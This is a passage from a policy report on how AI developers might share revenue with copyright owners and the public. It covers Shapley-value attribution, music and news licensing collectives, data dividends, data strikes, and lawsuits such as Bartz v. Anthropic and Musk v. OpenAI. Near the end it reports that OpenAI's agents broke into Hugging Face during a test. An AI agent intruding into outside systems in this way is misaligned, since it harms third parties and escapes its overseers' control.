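| Courier | 5 million | 50% | 35% | $10 million |
| Gazette | 4 million | 40% | 35% | $10 million |
| Medical journals | 1 million | 10% | 30% | $30 million |

The count underpays the journals, which have few articles but no substitute. But an owner can game the Shapley value too. If the Gazette registered an identical copy of its archive under another name, its two entries would together receive 43 percent and the Courier's share would fall to 27 percent. A pool would have to find and merge duplicates before calculating shares.

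The number of groups is a bigger obstacle, because each group would need its own trained model. Three owners form 7 groups, but 20 owners form more than a million. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), by Jiachen Wang, Zhun Deng and colleagues, proposes a version for generative AI. For each picture a system generates, v(S) is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on group S's works would have produced it. Each owner's Shapley value is then converted into a share of the royalty on that picture.

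The researchers limited the computation by including only a few owners and by fine-tuning an existing image generator (training it further) for each group of owners, instead of building a new one each time. In tests on paintings and company logos, the largest share generally went to the source that the picture resembled. These were small tests with fairly obvious answers. Fine-tuning also leaves out the people who made the original generator's training images, and at a frontier developer such people would be most of the claimants.

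Later work has cut the computation much further. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), by Wang, Prateek Mittal, Dawn Song and Ruoxi Jia, estimates each example's contribution while the model trains, from the effect of each training step on the model's errors. The method needs no retraining and added little computation when applied to a small language model. But the developer has to run the calculation during training, and outsiders would have to trust the result.

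The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Wang and Jia reported in 2023 that randomness in training can change how contributors rank from one run to the next. In 2024, Wang, Jia and others proved that selecting training data by Shapley value can be no better than selecting it at random unless the value function meets certain conditions. Selecting data is a different task from dividing money, but an owner who received a small payment would still raise this result as an objection.

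STIM is trying a commercial form of attribution with its first licensee, a Stockholm start-up called Songfox. Sureel, another Swedish company, estimates how much each licensed recording influenced a generated song, and STIM uses the estimates to share out money from the output. STIM calls the technique relatively new and untested, and when attribution isn't reliable it will fall back on how the service used the works in training. Sureel's technology has to be part of the model from training onwards. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* points out that the licence therefore doesn't help artists who want payment from generators such as Suno, which were trained without it.

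A new pool should probably count works for training and record uses for everything else, and test attribution on a small part of the money first. If the shares change a lot between two runs on the same data, the method isn't reliable enough to set people's payments.

### What one percent would pay

One percent of the example company's revenue is $2 billion in both the ordinary and loss-making years, and $30 billion in the windfall year. The payment per work depends mostly on whose works are in the pool. For comparison, publishers licensed 20 million research papers to an AI start-up in October 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up*, 2026), and the MLC has 52 million songs. A pool that covered text, images, code and music across the web could easily reach a billion works.

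| Works in the pool | Per work, ordinary year | Per work, windfall year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $100 | $1,500 |
| 52 million | $38 | $577 |
| 1 billion | $2 | $30 |

If the collector keeps a tenth, a novelist with ten books in the billion-work pool receives $18 in the ordinary year and $270 in the windfall year. For a newspaper with five million articles, the figures are $9 million and $135 million. The pool could matter to an institution with a big archive, but at this rate it would not replace a writer's lost income. Other developers would presumably pay too, but even five companies of the same size would bring the novelist $90 in the ordinary year.

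### Whether owners may refuse

In the newspaper example, the Courier's Shapley share is 35 percent, but the developer would lose only $10 million of revenue if the Courier withheld its work. If both newspapers withheld theirs, the developer would lose $70 million. Owners of interchangeable works therefore have far more bargaining power as a group, as long as none of them makes a separate deal.

A publisher can join the Internet Licensing Collective one month, leave the next and sell its content separately at any time, according to *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026). This makes it easy for the collective to recruit members, but it also makes it hard to threaten a developer with withholding their content. A developer that needs only one of the two newspapers can sign with the Courier and ignore the Gazette.

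STIM gives owners the clearest right to refuse. Since June 2026 it has represented its members' AI rights unless they opt out, but it can't license a work until the creator approves it for AI use (STIM (2026)). The disadvantage is a small catalogue. The first version of the licence covered only songwriters and publishers whom STIM had asked individually.

Collecting societies often have less freedom than their members to refuse a licence. German law requires them to license applicants on reasonable terms, and antitrust settlements dating from 1941 impose a similar duty on ASCAP and BMI in the United States. Germany's GEMA can sue a developer that uses its songs without a licence, and in July 2026 a Munich court barred Suno from using songs such as "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5" without consent, though the ruling is not final (*KI-Urteil* (2026)). But if Suno agreed to pay a reasonable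 rate, GEMA would probably have to license it.

Nordic countries have a compromise called extended collective licensing (ECL). A society that represents enough owners in its field negotiates freely with a user, and the law then extends the agreement to owners who never joined. Those owners can opt out, but few do, according to the 2024 presentation *ECL as a solution for training of AI*. The developer therefore gets a nearly complete catalogue.

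India's committee considered both this system and voluntary licences inadequate, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model*. Its December 2025 working paper proposes letting developers train on any copyrighted work they have lawful access to, in return for a royalty set by law (Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Developers would pay only after launching a commercial product (Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*, 2025). A copyright society would distribute the money.

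Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from the proposal because it wanted an exception without payment. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* objected that the proposal creates new legal rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that go with them. An official said that month that the government was working to change the copyright law within three years (LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025)).

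A compulsory licence gives the developer certainty and pays small owners whose refusal would have made no noticeable difference. The owners of irreplaceable works lose the most. They could still keep their works behind a paywall, but a developer that paid for lawful access could apparently train on them.

### Whether a licence can touch safety or pace

Owners who can refuse to license their work can set conditions beyond payment, and owners already do. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, developers must label the output as AI-generated, forbid uses the licence doesn't allow and protect the royalties of conventional music. RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard* lets a publisher set different terms for training and for search, and for commercial, government and educational users.

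None of these published terms requires a safety test or limits how capable a model may become. STIM's licence comes closest to affecting the pace of development, because a developer needs a new one each time it retrains the model. Owners could in principle withhold the new licence until the developer met some condition, but in practice the rule ensures another payment, and a frontier developer could drop the Swedish songs without delaying its next model.

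The right to refuse a licence could matter more for dangerous knowledge. A publisher of virology journals might license its archive for training only if the developer left out papers on making viruses more transmissible. Developers could ignore that condition, and other copies of the papers may be available, but under an Indian-style compulsory licence the publisher could not set the condition.

A high enough royalty can also discourage safety work, as in the example of the company's safety test. The test would gain the company $100 million before royalties but add $7 billion to the sales on which royalties are due. The company would still run the test with a 1 percent royalty, which would cost it $70 million, but would skip it at GEMA's 30 percent, which would cost $2.1 billion.

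### Whether fees favour large developers

A royalty set as a percentage of revenue takes the same share from a start-up as from a large company, and one blanket licence saves a small company from negotiating with thousands of owners. The Internet Licensing Collective's rising percentage favours newcomers more, as does India's plan to charge nothing before a commercial launch. Large developers have an advantage when owners sell licences individually, because they can afford the lawyers and the advance payments.

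Other details work against small companies. If a start-up's free version generates a lot of music, GEMA's minimum can fall due before the company has any income. Attribution technology also takes up a larger share of a small training budget. And a start-up with a single product can't use bundling as a large company can.

A fee on new training may give the greatest advantage to the developers who trained first, because it would charge newcomers for material that those developers had already used without paying. GEMA's charge on output applies to both groups, which makes it a better template for a pool than a fee for each training run, even if its 30 percent rate is far too high for a general-purpose developer.

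## Paying everyone a data dividend

A data dividend pays everyone the same amount, including people who have never published anything. Recipients don't have to prove that a model learned from them, and administrators don't have to find out whose works a developer used or how much each one mattered, as the managers of a royalty pool do.

One argument for paying everyone is practical. At 1 percent of the example company's revenue, a work in a billion-work pool earned $2 in an ordinary year, which is hardly worth the cost of identifying its owner. Another argument is that a great many people helped build the models, because developers trained them on forum posts, product reviews, holiday photos and encyclopedia corrections as well as novels.

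### From wages to a dividend

The idea began as a demand for wages. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that people should be paid for what they put online. Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors later turned this into an economic proposal in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). Technology companies treat users' data as capital that they collect for nothing, and the paper proposes that they treat it at least partly as labour.

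They blame the missing wage on monopsony, a market with so few buyers that sellers have to accept whatever the buyers offer. They expect the dominant companies to resist paying, and think competition, regulation or a labour movement of data producers could counter that resistance. In an article for Brookings, they suggest that paid data work could also give people "a new source of meaning" if automation removed many traditional jobs.

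A data dividend pays the same amount to someone who deletes every account as to someone who posts all day. Unlike a wage, it does not reward people for supplying more or better data, and recipients cannot turn down a low rate by withholding their data, as workers can by withholding their labour. A flat payment is much simpler to run, but it is unclear who would bargain over its size.

In his first State of the State address as governor of California, in February 2019, Gavin Newsom said he had asked his staff to develop a "Data Dividend" because "your data has value and it belongs to you" (Fox Business' *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California*). He did not indicate whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else, according to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*.

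Privacy groups pledged to oppose the plan if it meant paying people for the use of their personal data, according to the Benton Institute's *Privacy Groups Disturbed by California Governor's Data-Dividend Plan*. Such payments could lead poorer people to sell their privacy. A tax with its revenue shared equally among all Californians would have avoided this problem, since nobody would have had to give up data to qualify, but Newsom never committed to that version. California did not enact a data dividend.

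### A fee on every word

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, proposed a dividend funded by fees on AI output in *The AI Dividend* (2023), on the blog Schneier on Security. Large companies would pay a tenth of a cent for every word their AI systems generate in the United States, with similar fees for images. The Commerce Department would divide the money equally among all residents. Schneier and Raghavan expected this to bring each person a couple of hundred dollars a year.

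They rejected any attempt to trace contributions. Even the developers cannot say exactly where a given sentence came from, and finding out would mean prying into what people had written. Paying by the word would also encourage people to write "endless drivel" or have an AI system write it.

A policy outline by Raghavan and Schneier (2023), also called *The AI Dividend*, sets out the rules. American companies with annual revenue above $10 million would pay the fee, as would foreign companies of any size, so that nobody could avoid it by moving abroad. Companies would owe it even on free services. A model would be exempt only if everyone whose data went into it had explicitly granted the right to use that data for AI when they created the data, and hardly any general-purpose model could meet that condition. The Commerce Department would pay out the whole fund every quarter and could spend no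 more than 1 percent on administration. Only adults would receive payments under the outline, although the essay described payments to every resident.

A reader of Schneier on Security calculated that the fee would multiply the price of one of OpenAI's cheaper models by about 350. Raghavan and Schneier had argued that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would be affordable for most uses, because a human writer costs so much more. That may be true of a finished article, but it is much less plausible for systems that generate thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer.

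Suppose that half of the example company's business is American, that a tenth of its tokens are output, and that each token is about three quarters of a word. In an ordinary year it would owe roughly $3.75 trillion, almost 19 times its worldwide revenue. To avoid paying that, the company would generate far fewer words, and the dividend would shrink. Charging a percentage of revenue instead avoids this problem.

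In 2026 politicians have used the data argument mostly to support public ownership. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, told a crowd in Arlington that if companies use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center*). Under his plan, however, citizens would own part of the AI companies, and the cheques would depend on the companies' profits. Bernie Sanders defends his $1,000 payment in much the same way, as Wright (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*.

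The computer scientist Nick Vincent (2026) would keep the payment tied to data through a "presumptive commons-rent tax". The government would presume that the abilities of a developer's models come from the common stock of data and tax the developer accordingly. A developer could avoid the tax by showing which data had produced which capabilities. Officials would no longer have to rank companies by how much they depend on data, for example by counting their users.

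Of these proposals, Vincent's does the most to change a developer's conduct, because it rewards keeping records that developers now often lack or keep secret. Its weakness is that someone would have to judge the evidence, while attribution methods are still unreliable and a developer would naturally present the results that lowered its tax.

### What $100 a year would cost

Paying 342 million US residents $100 each would cost $34.2 billion a year. The table shows what the example company would owe if it paid alone, and what it would owe if the payment went to all 8 billion people in the world. The windfall figures assume its token price stays at $2 per million.

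| $100 a year for | Total | Share of revenue, ordinary year | Fee per million tokens, ordinary year | Share of revenue, windfall year | Fee per million tokens, windfall year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every US resident | $34.2 billion | 17% | 34 cents | 1.1% | 2 cents |
| Everyone in the world | $800 billion | 400% | $8 | 27% | 53 cents |

In the ordinary year, the American dividend would take $34.2 billion of the company's $40 billion profit unless customers paid higher prices. In the loss-making year, it would nearly double the loss. At about 17 percent of revenue, the dividend would also lead the company to skip its safety test, as GEMA's 30 percent would. Five companies of the same size could split the dividend by paying about 3.4 percent of revenue each, close to the 3 percent that Dario Amodei and Greg Casar have suggested. But if the fee applied only to sales in the United States,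 as Schneier and Raghavan intended, and those sales were half of the total, the rate would have to double to raise the same amount.

Dividing the same $34.2 billion among the whole world would give each person $4.28. Several readers of Schneier on Security objected that Americans had not written the internet by themselves. Schneier and Raghavan had suggested that other countries charge their own fees on AI used within their borders, and argued that American data is the most valuable for services used in America. Separate national fees would work reasonably well for France or Japan, but would bring very little to a country whose people wrote a good deal of the training data and buy few AI services.

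### What Alaska's payments did

Alaska's yearly dividend goes to nearly every resident, including children. It has usually exceeded $1,000 since 1996 and typically equals 2 to 6 percent of the state's personal income. It matters most in rural areas with few paid jobs. In a 2017 survey, 40 percent of Alaskans said the dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives, and 20 percent said they had made no difference.

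The usual worry about such payments is that people will work less. This is hard to test in Alaska because almost everyone there gets the money, leaving no comparable group without it. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) instead compares Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, mainly western ones such as Utah and Wyoming. The average was chosen to match Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education before the dividend began.

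Employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison states, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, higher, and the increase was largest among married women. People with jobs worked about 0.8 fewer hours a week, but that estimate is less certain because the comparison states matched Alaska's hours less closely.

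To see how easily chance could produce such results, Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times with other states or other starting years. About 94 percent of these placebo tests produced a larger difference in employment than the real one. Jones and Marinescu think people worked a little less because of the money, but that spending it in local shops created jobs for others. Earlier research on lottery winners and on local spending implies a net fall in employment of about 0.7 percentage points. That figure is well within the study's confidence interval, so the study can't rule out a modest decline in work, though it does rule out a collapse.

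The study also has only five years of data from before the dividend, and those years were unusual because workers finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977 and the state abolished its income tax in 1980. For this reason, Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, recommend caution about long-run estimates. They studied the job market in the months after each October payment between 1994 and 2017. Because Alaska's job market swings sharply with the seasons, they compared those same months between years with large and small dividends.

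For each extra $1,000 per person, employed women worked 1.25 fewer hours a week in the following months, and mothers of young children accounted for much of the drop. Men's employment rose by 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that businesses hired as people spent the money. Overall, work fell by 1.6 percent in those months, or 0.8 percent over a full year. If the effects shrink in proportion to the payment, a $100 dividend would cut employed women's work by less than eight minutes a week for a few months.

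Bibler and colleagues also cite research that found changes in crime and substance abuse just after the payments, and suggest that spreading them over the year might help. Schneier and Raghavan's quarterly cheques would do that. But the Alaskan evidence covers only recipients. Alaska pays them from investment returns, while a data dividend would come from a charge on AI, which might raise prices or slow the use of AI.

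### Whether the public can withhold its data

Supporters of data as labour hoped that users could strike, as workers do for higher wages. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) tested this idea on recommender systems, which predict what each user will like. People in a data strike keep using a service but withhold their data, while those in a boycott leave altogether.

The researchers used a million film ratings from about 6,000 users of the website MovieLens. To simulate a strike, they deleted the ratings of a random group of users and retrained the recommendation system on the rest. The strikers then received a generic list ranked by average rating, while everyone else received personal recommendations from the retrained system. The score was the proportion of the films people liked that the system placed high on their lists.

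With everyone's data, the system found 77.4 percent of those films. When 30 percent of users boycotted it, the score fell to 53.9 percent, mostly because the people who had left could no longer receive recommendations. When 30 percent went on strike, it fell only to 76.7 percent. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reported that such a strike could halve the system's accuracy. This overstates the result, because the strike halved only the benefit of personalisation, which was 1.4 percentage points. That benefit can still be worth a lot of money, and Netflix has valued its personalised recommendations at about $1 billion.

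Strikes worked less well against a larger system. With 20 times as many ratings, a 30 percent strike removed 37 percent of the benefit of personalisation. Users who didn't strike lost 4.2 percent, compared with 25.4 percent in the smaller system, because the remaining ratings contained much the same information as the missing ones. A strike by 77 percent of users was needed to hurt the others as much as a 30 percent strike did in the smaller system.

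A 30 percent strike would be difficult to organise. Vincent and colleagues call it realistic because surveys found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers had at some point bought or avoided a product for political reasons. But avoiding a brand once takes much less commitment than deleting years of data. Everyone would also receive the same dividend whether or not they joined the strike, which gives each person a reason to leave striking to others.

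These results probably exaggerate what a strike could do to a frontier developer today. In the simulation the strikers' past data disappears, but a developer keeps its copies of the web, and a trained model retains what it learned. European law lets people have their personal data erased, but removing its influence from a finished model generally requires further training. A language model also learns from far more text than MovieLens had ratings, so any one group's contribution is easier to replace. And most of the damage in the larger simulation came from the strikers' own recommendations getting worse, whereas a chatbot can answer a stranger's question almost as well as a regular user's.

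Synthetic data weakens the threat further, because developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Schneier and Raghavan argued in 2023 that a synthetic replacement for the public's data would be very expensive and almost certainly work worse. The models that generate synthetic text are still built on human writing, but developers already have that writing.

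The public can still withhold new material, such as its conversations with chatbots, and some groups have more to withhold than others. When half of the horror fans in the MovieLens data withheld their data, recommendations for the remaining horror fans lost about seven times as much accuracy as those for other users, although both losses were tiny. Speakers of a language with little text online might have similar leverage over a language model, but using it would make the service worse for their own community.

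Users could also give their data to a company's competitor, as Vincent and Hecht propose in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*. This would help even if the original company kept its copy. Other researchers have studied groups that coordinate changes to their data to steer what an algorithm learns. Even small groups can have some influence, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*. Neither tactic requires developers to delete anything, so both suit the present situation better than a strike.

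### Whether a payment ends the bargaining

Schneier and Raghavan's plan would give companies a compulsory licence to train on public data in return for the fee. The public would have to sell at a price set by the Commerce Department, and could no longer demand, for example, that developers leave out medical forums or publish what they had trained on. Because the fee rises with use, the cheque would also give people the same interest in AI's growth as a public stake would. Alaska's dividend gives residents a much weaker interest in oil production, since very little of the fund's growth now comes from new oil.

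However, the public has very little bargaining power to lose. People acting individually can't threaten a developer that already has their data, and they currently receive nothing. A dividend would establish in law that developers owe the public for its data, and the debate could then turn to how much. It would also give millions of people a reason to defend the arrangement. Jay Hammond, Alaska's governor when that state's dividend began, wanted it partly because he expected residents to protect a fund that paid them.

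Popularity did not fully protect Alaska's dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed part of the payment, cutting it to half of what the formula would have given. Residents had a strong interest in the money but no contract they could enforce.

The compulsory licence does more than the dividend cheque to end the public's bargaining power. A union's contract usually rules out strikes only until it expires, and a data licence could work the same way. If it lasted three years, for example, a public body could renegotiate the fee and conditions at each renewal. The licence would have to cover the sale of existing models as well as new training, because otherwise a developer that already had the data could let it lapse and keep selling its models. The public's leverage would then come mainly from the government's power to keep a product off the market, which is considerable in the United States but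 slight in a small country.

If Congress fixed the dividend at $100 a person, the cost to the example company would fall from 17 percent of revenue in the ordinary year to about 1 percent in the windfall year. If Congress instead fixed it at 17 percent of revenue, each resident would receive $1,500 in the windfall year.

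## Winning a share of the profits in court

Anyone a developer has wronged can sue under existing law, whereas a data dividend requires new legislation. Lawsuits have so far been the fastest way to get money from a frontier developer. Authors who sued Anthropic began receiving payments in November 2026, when Congress had not yet enacted a public stake, a token tax or a data dividend.

### What a court can award

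Disgorgement takes away what a wrongdoer gained, even if the victim lost less. American courts usually limit it to net profit. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a couple had raised money for a cancer centre and never built it. The Supreme Court held that the SEC could generally recover only a wrongdoer's profit after legitimate expenses, and should return it to the victims.

Copyright law also lets an owner recover losses, plus any of the infringer's profit "attributable to the infringement" and not already counted in those losses. To claim the profit, the owner has to prove only the infringer's revenue. The infringer must then prove its costs and show how much of the profit came from something other than the copied work. Lawyers call this last step apportionment.

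The classic case concerns the 1932 film *Letty Lynton*, which MGM partly copied from a play. A trial court awarded the playwrights the film's entire profit, about $587,000. The appeals court cut this to a fifth because Joan Crawford and MGM's publicity had also sold tickets, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1940. Experts had put the play's contribution at 5 to 12 percent, but the judges deliberately set the share higher to err in the playwrights' favour.

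A later case against MGM is closer to AI. MGM's Las Vegas hotel used songs from the musical *Kismet* in a stage show, and in 1989 an appeals court awarded the owners 9 percent of the show's profit. The court also awarded them 2 percent of the hotel's profit, because the show drew gamblers. A company that sells a general-purpose model is more like the hotel than the show.

Owners who registered their copyright in time can ask for statutory damages instead, which a court sets for each work without calculating anyone's profit. The award is normally between $750 and $30,000, but the court can go up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or down to $200 if it was innocent.

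Most large cases end in a settlement, a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim for an agreed price. The price depends on what each side expects a court to award, and the parties can add terms that no judge would order, such as a licence.

### Apportionment and the example company

Suppose a court finds that the example company trained its model on pirated copies of 500,000 books. The books made up 1 percent of the training text, but one expert estimates that they accounted for 10 percent of the model's commercial value because they were so well written. The company could have bought them for $20 each.

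| Measure of the award | Ordinary year | Windfall year | Loss-making year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of buying the books | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1% of profit, by share of text | $0.4 billion | $15 billion | nothing |
| 10% of profit, by share of value | $4 billion | $150 billion | nothing |
| All profit, if the company can't prove what else earned it | $40 billion | $1.5 trillion | nothing |
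| Statutory damages, $750 a book | $375 million | $375 million | $375 million |
| Statutory damages, $150,000 a book | $75 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion |

The facts are the same in every row, yet the award in an ordinary year ranges from $10 million to $75 billion. Each side would hire an economist to defend the row that favored it. Methods for measuring a work's contribution, such as the Shapley value, are not yet reliable enough to settle the argument. The books' owners would argue that the company must bear that uncertainty because the law puts the burden of proof on it. The company would reply that the owners must first show some connection between the books and its revenue, which courts do require when the profit is indirect.

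Statutory damages have one clear advantage over a share of profit, because a developer that is losing money still owes them in full. But they are a poor way to share a windfall, because at the highest rate they would bankrupt some developers in an ordinary year and take only 5 percent of the example company's profit in a windfall year.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, mostly from Library Genesis in 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books without permission was fair use if the company had acquired them legally, but that pirating them was not. Two days later another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar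 case, but said that better evidence of harm to book sales might have changed the result.

Anthropic therefore faced a trial only over how it had obtained the books, and it settled for $1.5 billion before the trial began. The settlement covers 482,460 books, far fewer than the company downloaded, because many files were duplicates and only books whose copyright had been registered in time qualified. Statutory damages for those books could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

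Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing. Even if they had won, an award of many billions might have violated Anthropic's right to due process. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026.

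Copyright owners filed claims for 91.3 percent of the listed books. The first payment was $2,203.56 a book, about 70 percent of the full amount, which implies a total of roughly $3,150 a book. The rest comes after Anthropic's last deposit, which was due within 30 days of its stock market listing. An author whose book is still in print with a trade publisher usually gets half of the payment.

The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees and received about $101.56 million, or 6.8 percent of the fund, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two firms that got no share of the fees have appealed. The legal fees and the estimated $15 million for administration come to only about 8 percent of the fund, close to the share GEMA keeps for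 collecting online royalties.

The $1.5 billion settlement was large for Anthropic when it agreed to pay. In August 2025, the company's annualized revenue was about $5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, it took in $1.5 billion about every eight days. Its listing raised $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026), and by then the settlement equaled a tenth of a percent of the company's value.

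Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and every copy made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve them. This will not affect its products, since Anthropic says that it trained no commercially released model on either collection. Some authors asked the court to order a licensing scheme, source credits in Claude's answers or the deletion of models. The judge refused because these requests went beyond the settlement.

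The settlement gives Anthropic no permission to use the books in future training, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic to fork over US$1.5 billion in watershed settlement with authors*. The authors gave up their claims over copying up to August 25, 2025, but they can still sue over later conduct or over anything Claude writes. This limit probably helped the settlement survive court review, since in 2011 a judge rejected a settlement between authors and Google over scanned books partly because it would have released future claims.

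One objector argued that the deal let AI companies settle mass piracy for less than it would have cost to license the books, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). A 2024 offer from HarperCollins gives this some support. The publisher offered its authors a three-year licence with a technology company at $5,000 a title, to be split between author and publisher. But after Alsup's ruling, Anthropic's lawful alternative was to buy a copy, and it had already begun buying and scanning printed books. Compared with the price of a $20 book, $3,150 a book is a heavy penalty. The case therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but no reason to ask authors for permission.

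### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sought disgorgement in his case against OpenAI. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and alleged that co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had deceived him by turning a charity into a business. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated the wrongful gains at $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion for OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft (Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

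Wazzan multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's ownership stake, then credited Musk with 50 to 75 percent of the result for his money and other help. According to Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, OpenAI replied that even if Musk won, he should recover no more than the face value of his donations. Wazzan's high estimate for OpenAI was almost 2,900 times that amount.

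Both positions are hard to defend. If OpenAI had obtained the money by fraud, returning $38 million years later would let it keep almost everything the fraud had earned. But $38 million is a tiny part of what investors later put into OpenAI, and thousands of employees built its products. Justifying a share of more than half would take very good evidence that Musk's name and recruiting mattered more than the later investment and the employees' work combined. Drew reported in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree* that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was sceptical of the calculation at a hearing.

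The court never had to choose, because on May 18, 2026 a nine-person jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, which makes an appeal difficult because higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

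Musk had asked for the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the company's restructuring (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). An award near $130 billion would have been about as large as the nonprofit's whole stake when the restructuring closed. That would have made the suit a windfall-sharing claim for the public, enforced by a rival with his own AI company. Musk's motives would not have weakened the charity's claim, but he could have dropped or settled the case for reasons unrelated to the charity.

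### The music cases that became licences

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued two AI music companies, Suno and Udio, for training on their recordings. They asked for up to $150,000 a song. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both the next month. The companies did not disclose the sums.

These settlements changed the products. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated and agreed to build a new service on licensed music, where songs would stay inside the service. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones, stop downloads from free accounts and limit them for paying users. Warner's artists could decide whether to let Suno's users imitate their voices.

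The authors' lawyers would have found such terms much harder to get. They represented hundreds of thousands of owners, most of whom they had never met, and a court had to protect the absent owners from having their future rights signed away. Each record company, by contrast, could license its own enormous catalogue. The record companies also had more leverage, because a music generator is close to useless without recorded music, while a frontier developer can replace almost any group of books.

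The labels got a share of the income and a limit on songs that might compete with theirs on streaming services. This suited the labels but not any musician who wanted the generators shut down, because the generators became licensing partners instead.

### Suits that ask for different conduct

American regulators have sometimes made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy the facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. Some lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it built through its wrongdoing and not just the profit. Deletion is a severe penalty for a small app, but a court would be much more reluctant to order it for a model that a billion people use, and a developer could often train a replacement without the disputed data.

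California sued OpenAI over safety on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state is asking for civil penalties, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and abatement (cleaning up a public nuisance).

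Penalties may be the least important remedy. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the state would have to prove 600,000 violations to match the Bartz settlement, and it isn't obvious how to count violations in one cyberattack. Abatement can cost more. In a lead paint case, a California judge ordered three manufacturers to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making old houses safe, although an appeal narrowed the order and they settled for $305 million in 2019. An injunction could go further and require OpenAI to contain its agents in specified ways under a judge's supervision. But judges know little about containing AI agents and would probably depend on outside experts or on terms the company proposed.

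Four days earlier Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the same law. They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing the companies' own leaders on the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property, as private plaintiffs under this law have had to do since 2004. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can show this by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging. Even if the nonprofits meet this requirement, a state judge would be reluctant to halt an industry while Congress is debating how to regulate it.

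| Case | What the developer could lose | What it might have to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Buy books instead of pirating them |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Up to $109.4 billion, and its leaders | Return to its earlier structure (claim dismissed) |
| Record companies v. Suno and Udio | Undisclosed sums, then licence fees | Replace its models and restrict downloads |
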